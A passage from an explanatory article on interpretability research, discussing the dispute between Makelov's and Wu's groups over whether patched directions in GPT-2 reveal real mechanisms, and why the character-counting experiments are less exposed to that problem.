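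The reply is stronger on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the answer it was trained to return. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others, which is similar to the remedy for flexible alignment maps.

The two groups largely agree about what GPT-2 does. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swaps along the best direction worked about 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent of the time in the MLP. The groups disagree mostly about what a successful patch means. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that other researchers similarly argued in 2025 that whether the effect counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation. But the two-dimensional example shows that a successful patch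 does not establish what a component contributes in normal runs.

The circle, helix and character-counting experiments are less exposed to this problem because they patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider it less likely, and used directions derived from how the activations vary. Reading the weights directly gives further protection. Gurnee and colleagues passed the directions for character counts and line widths through a boundary head's matrices, which removed any part the head does not use. What remained of the two sets still matched almost perfectly.
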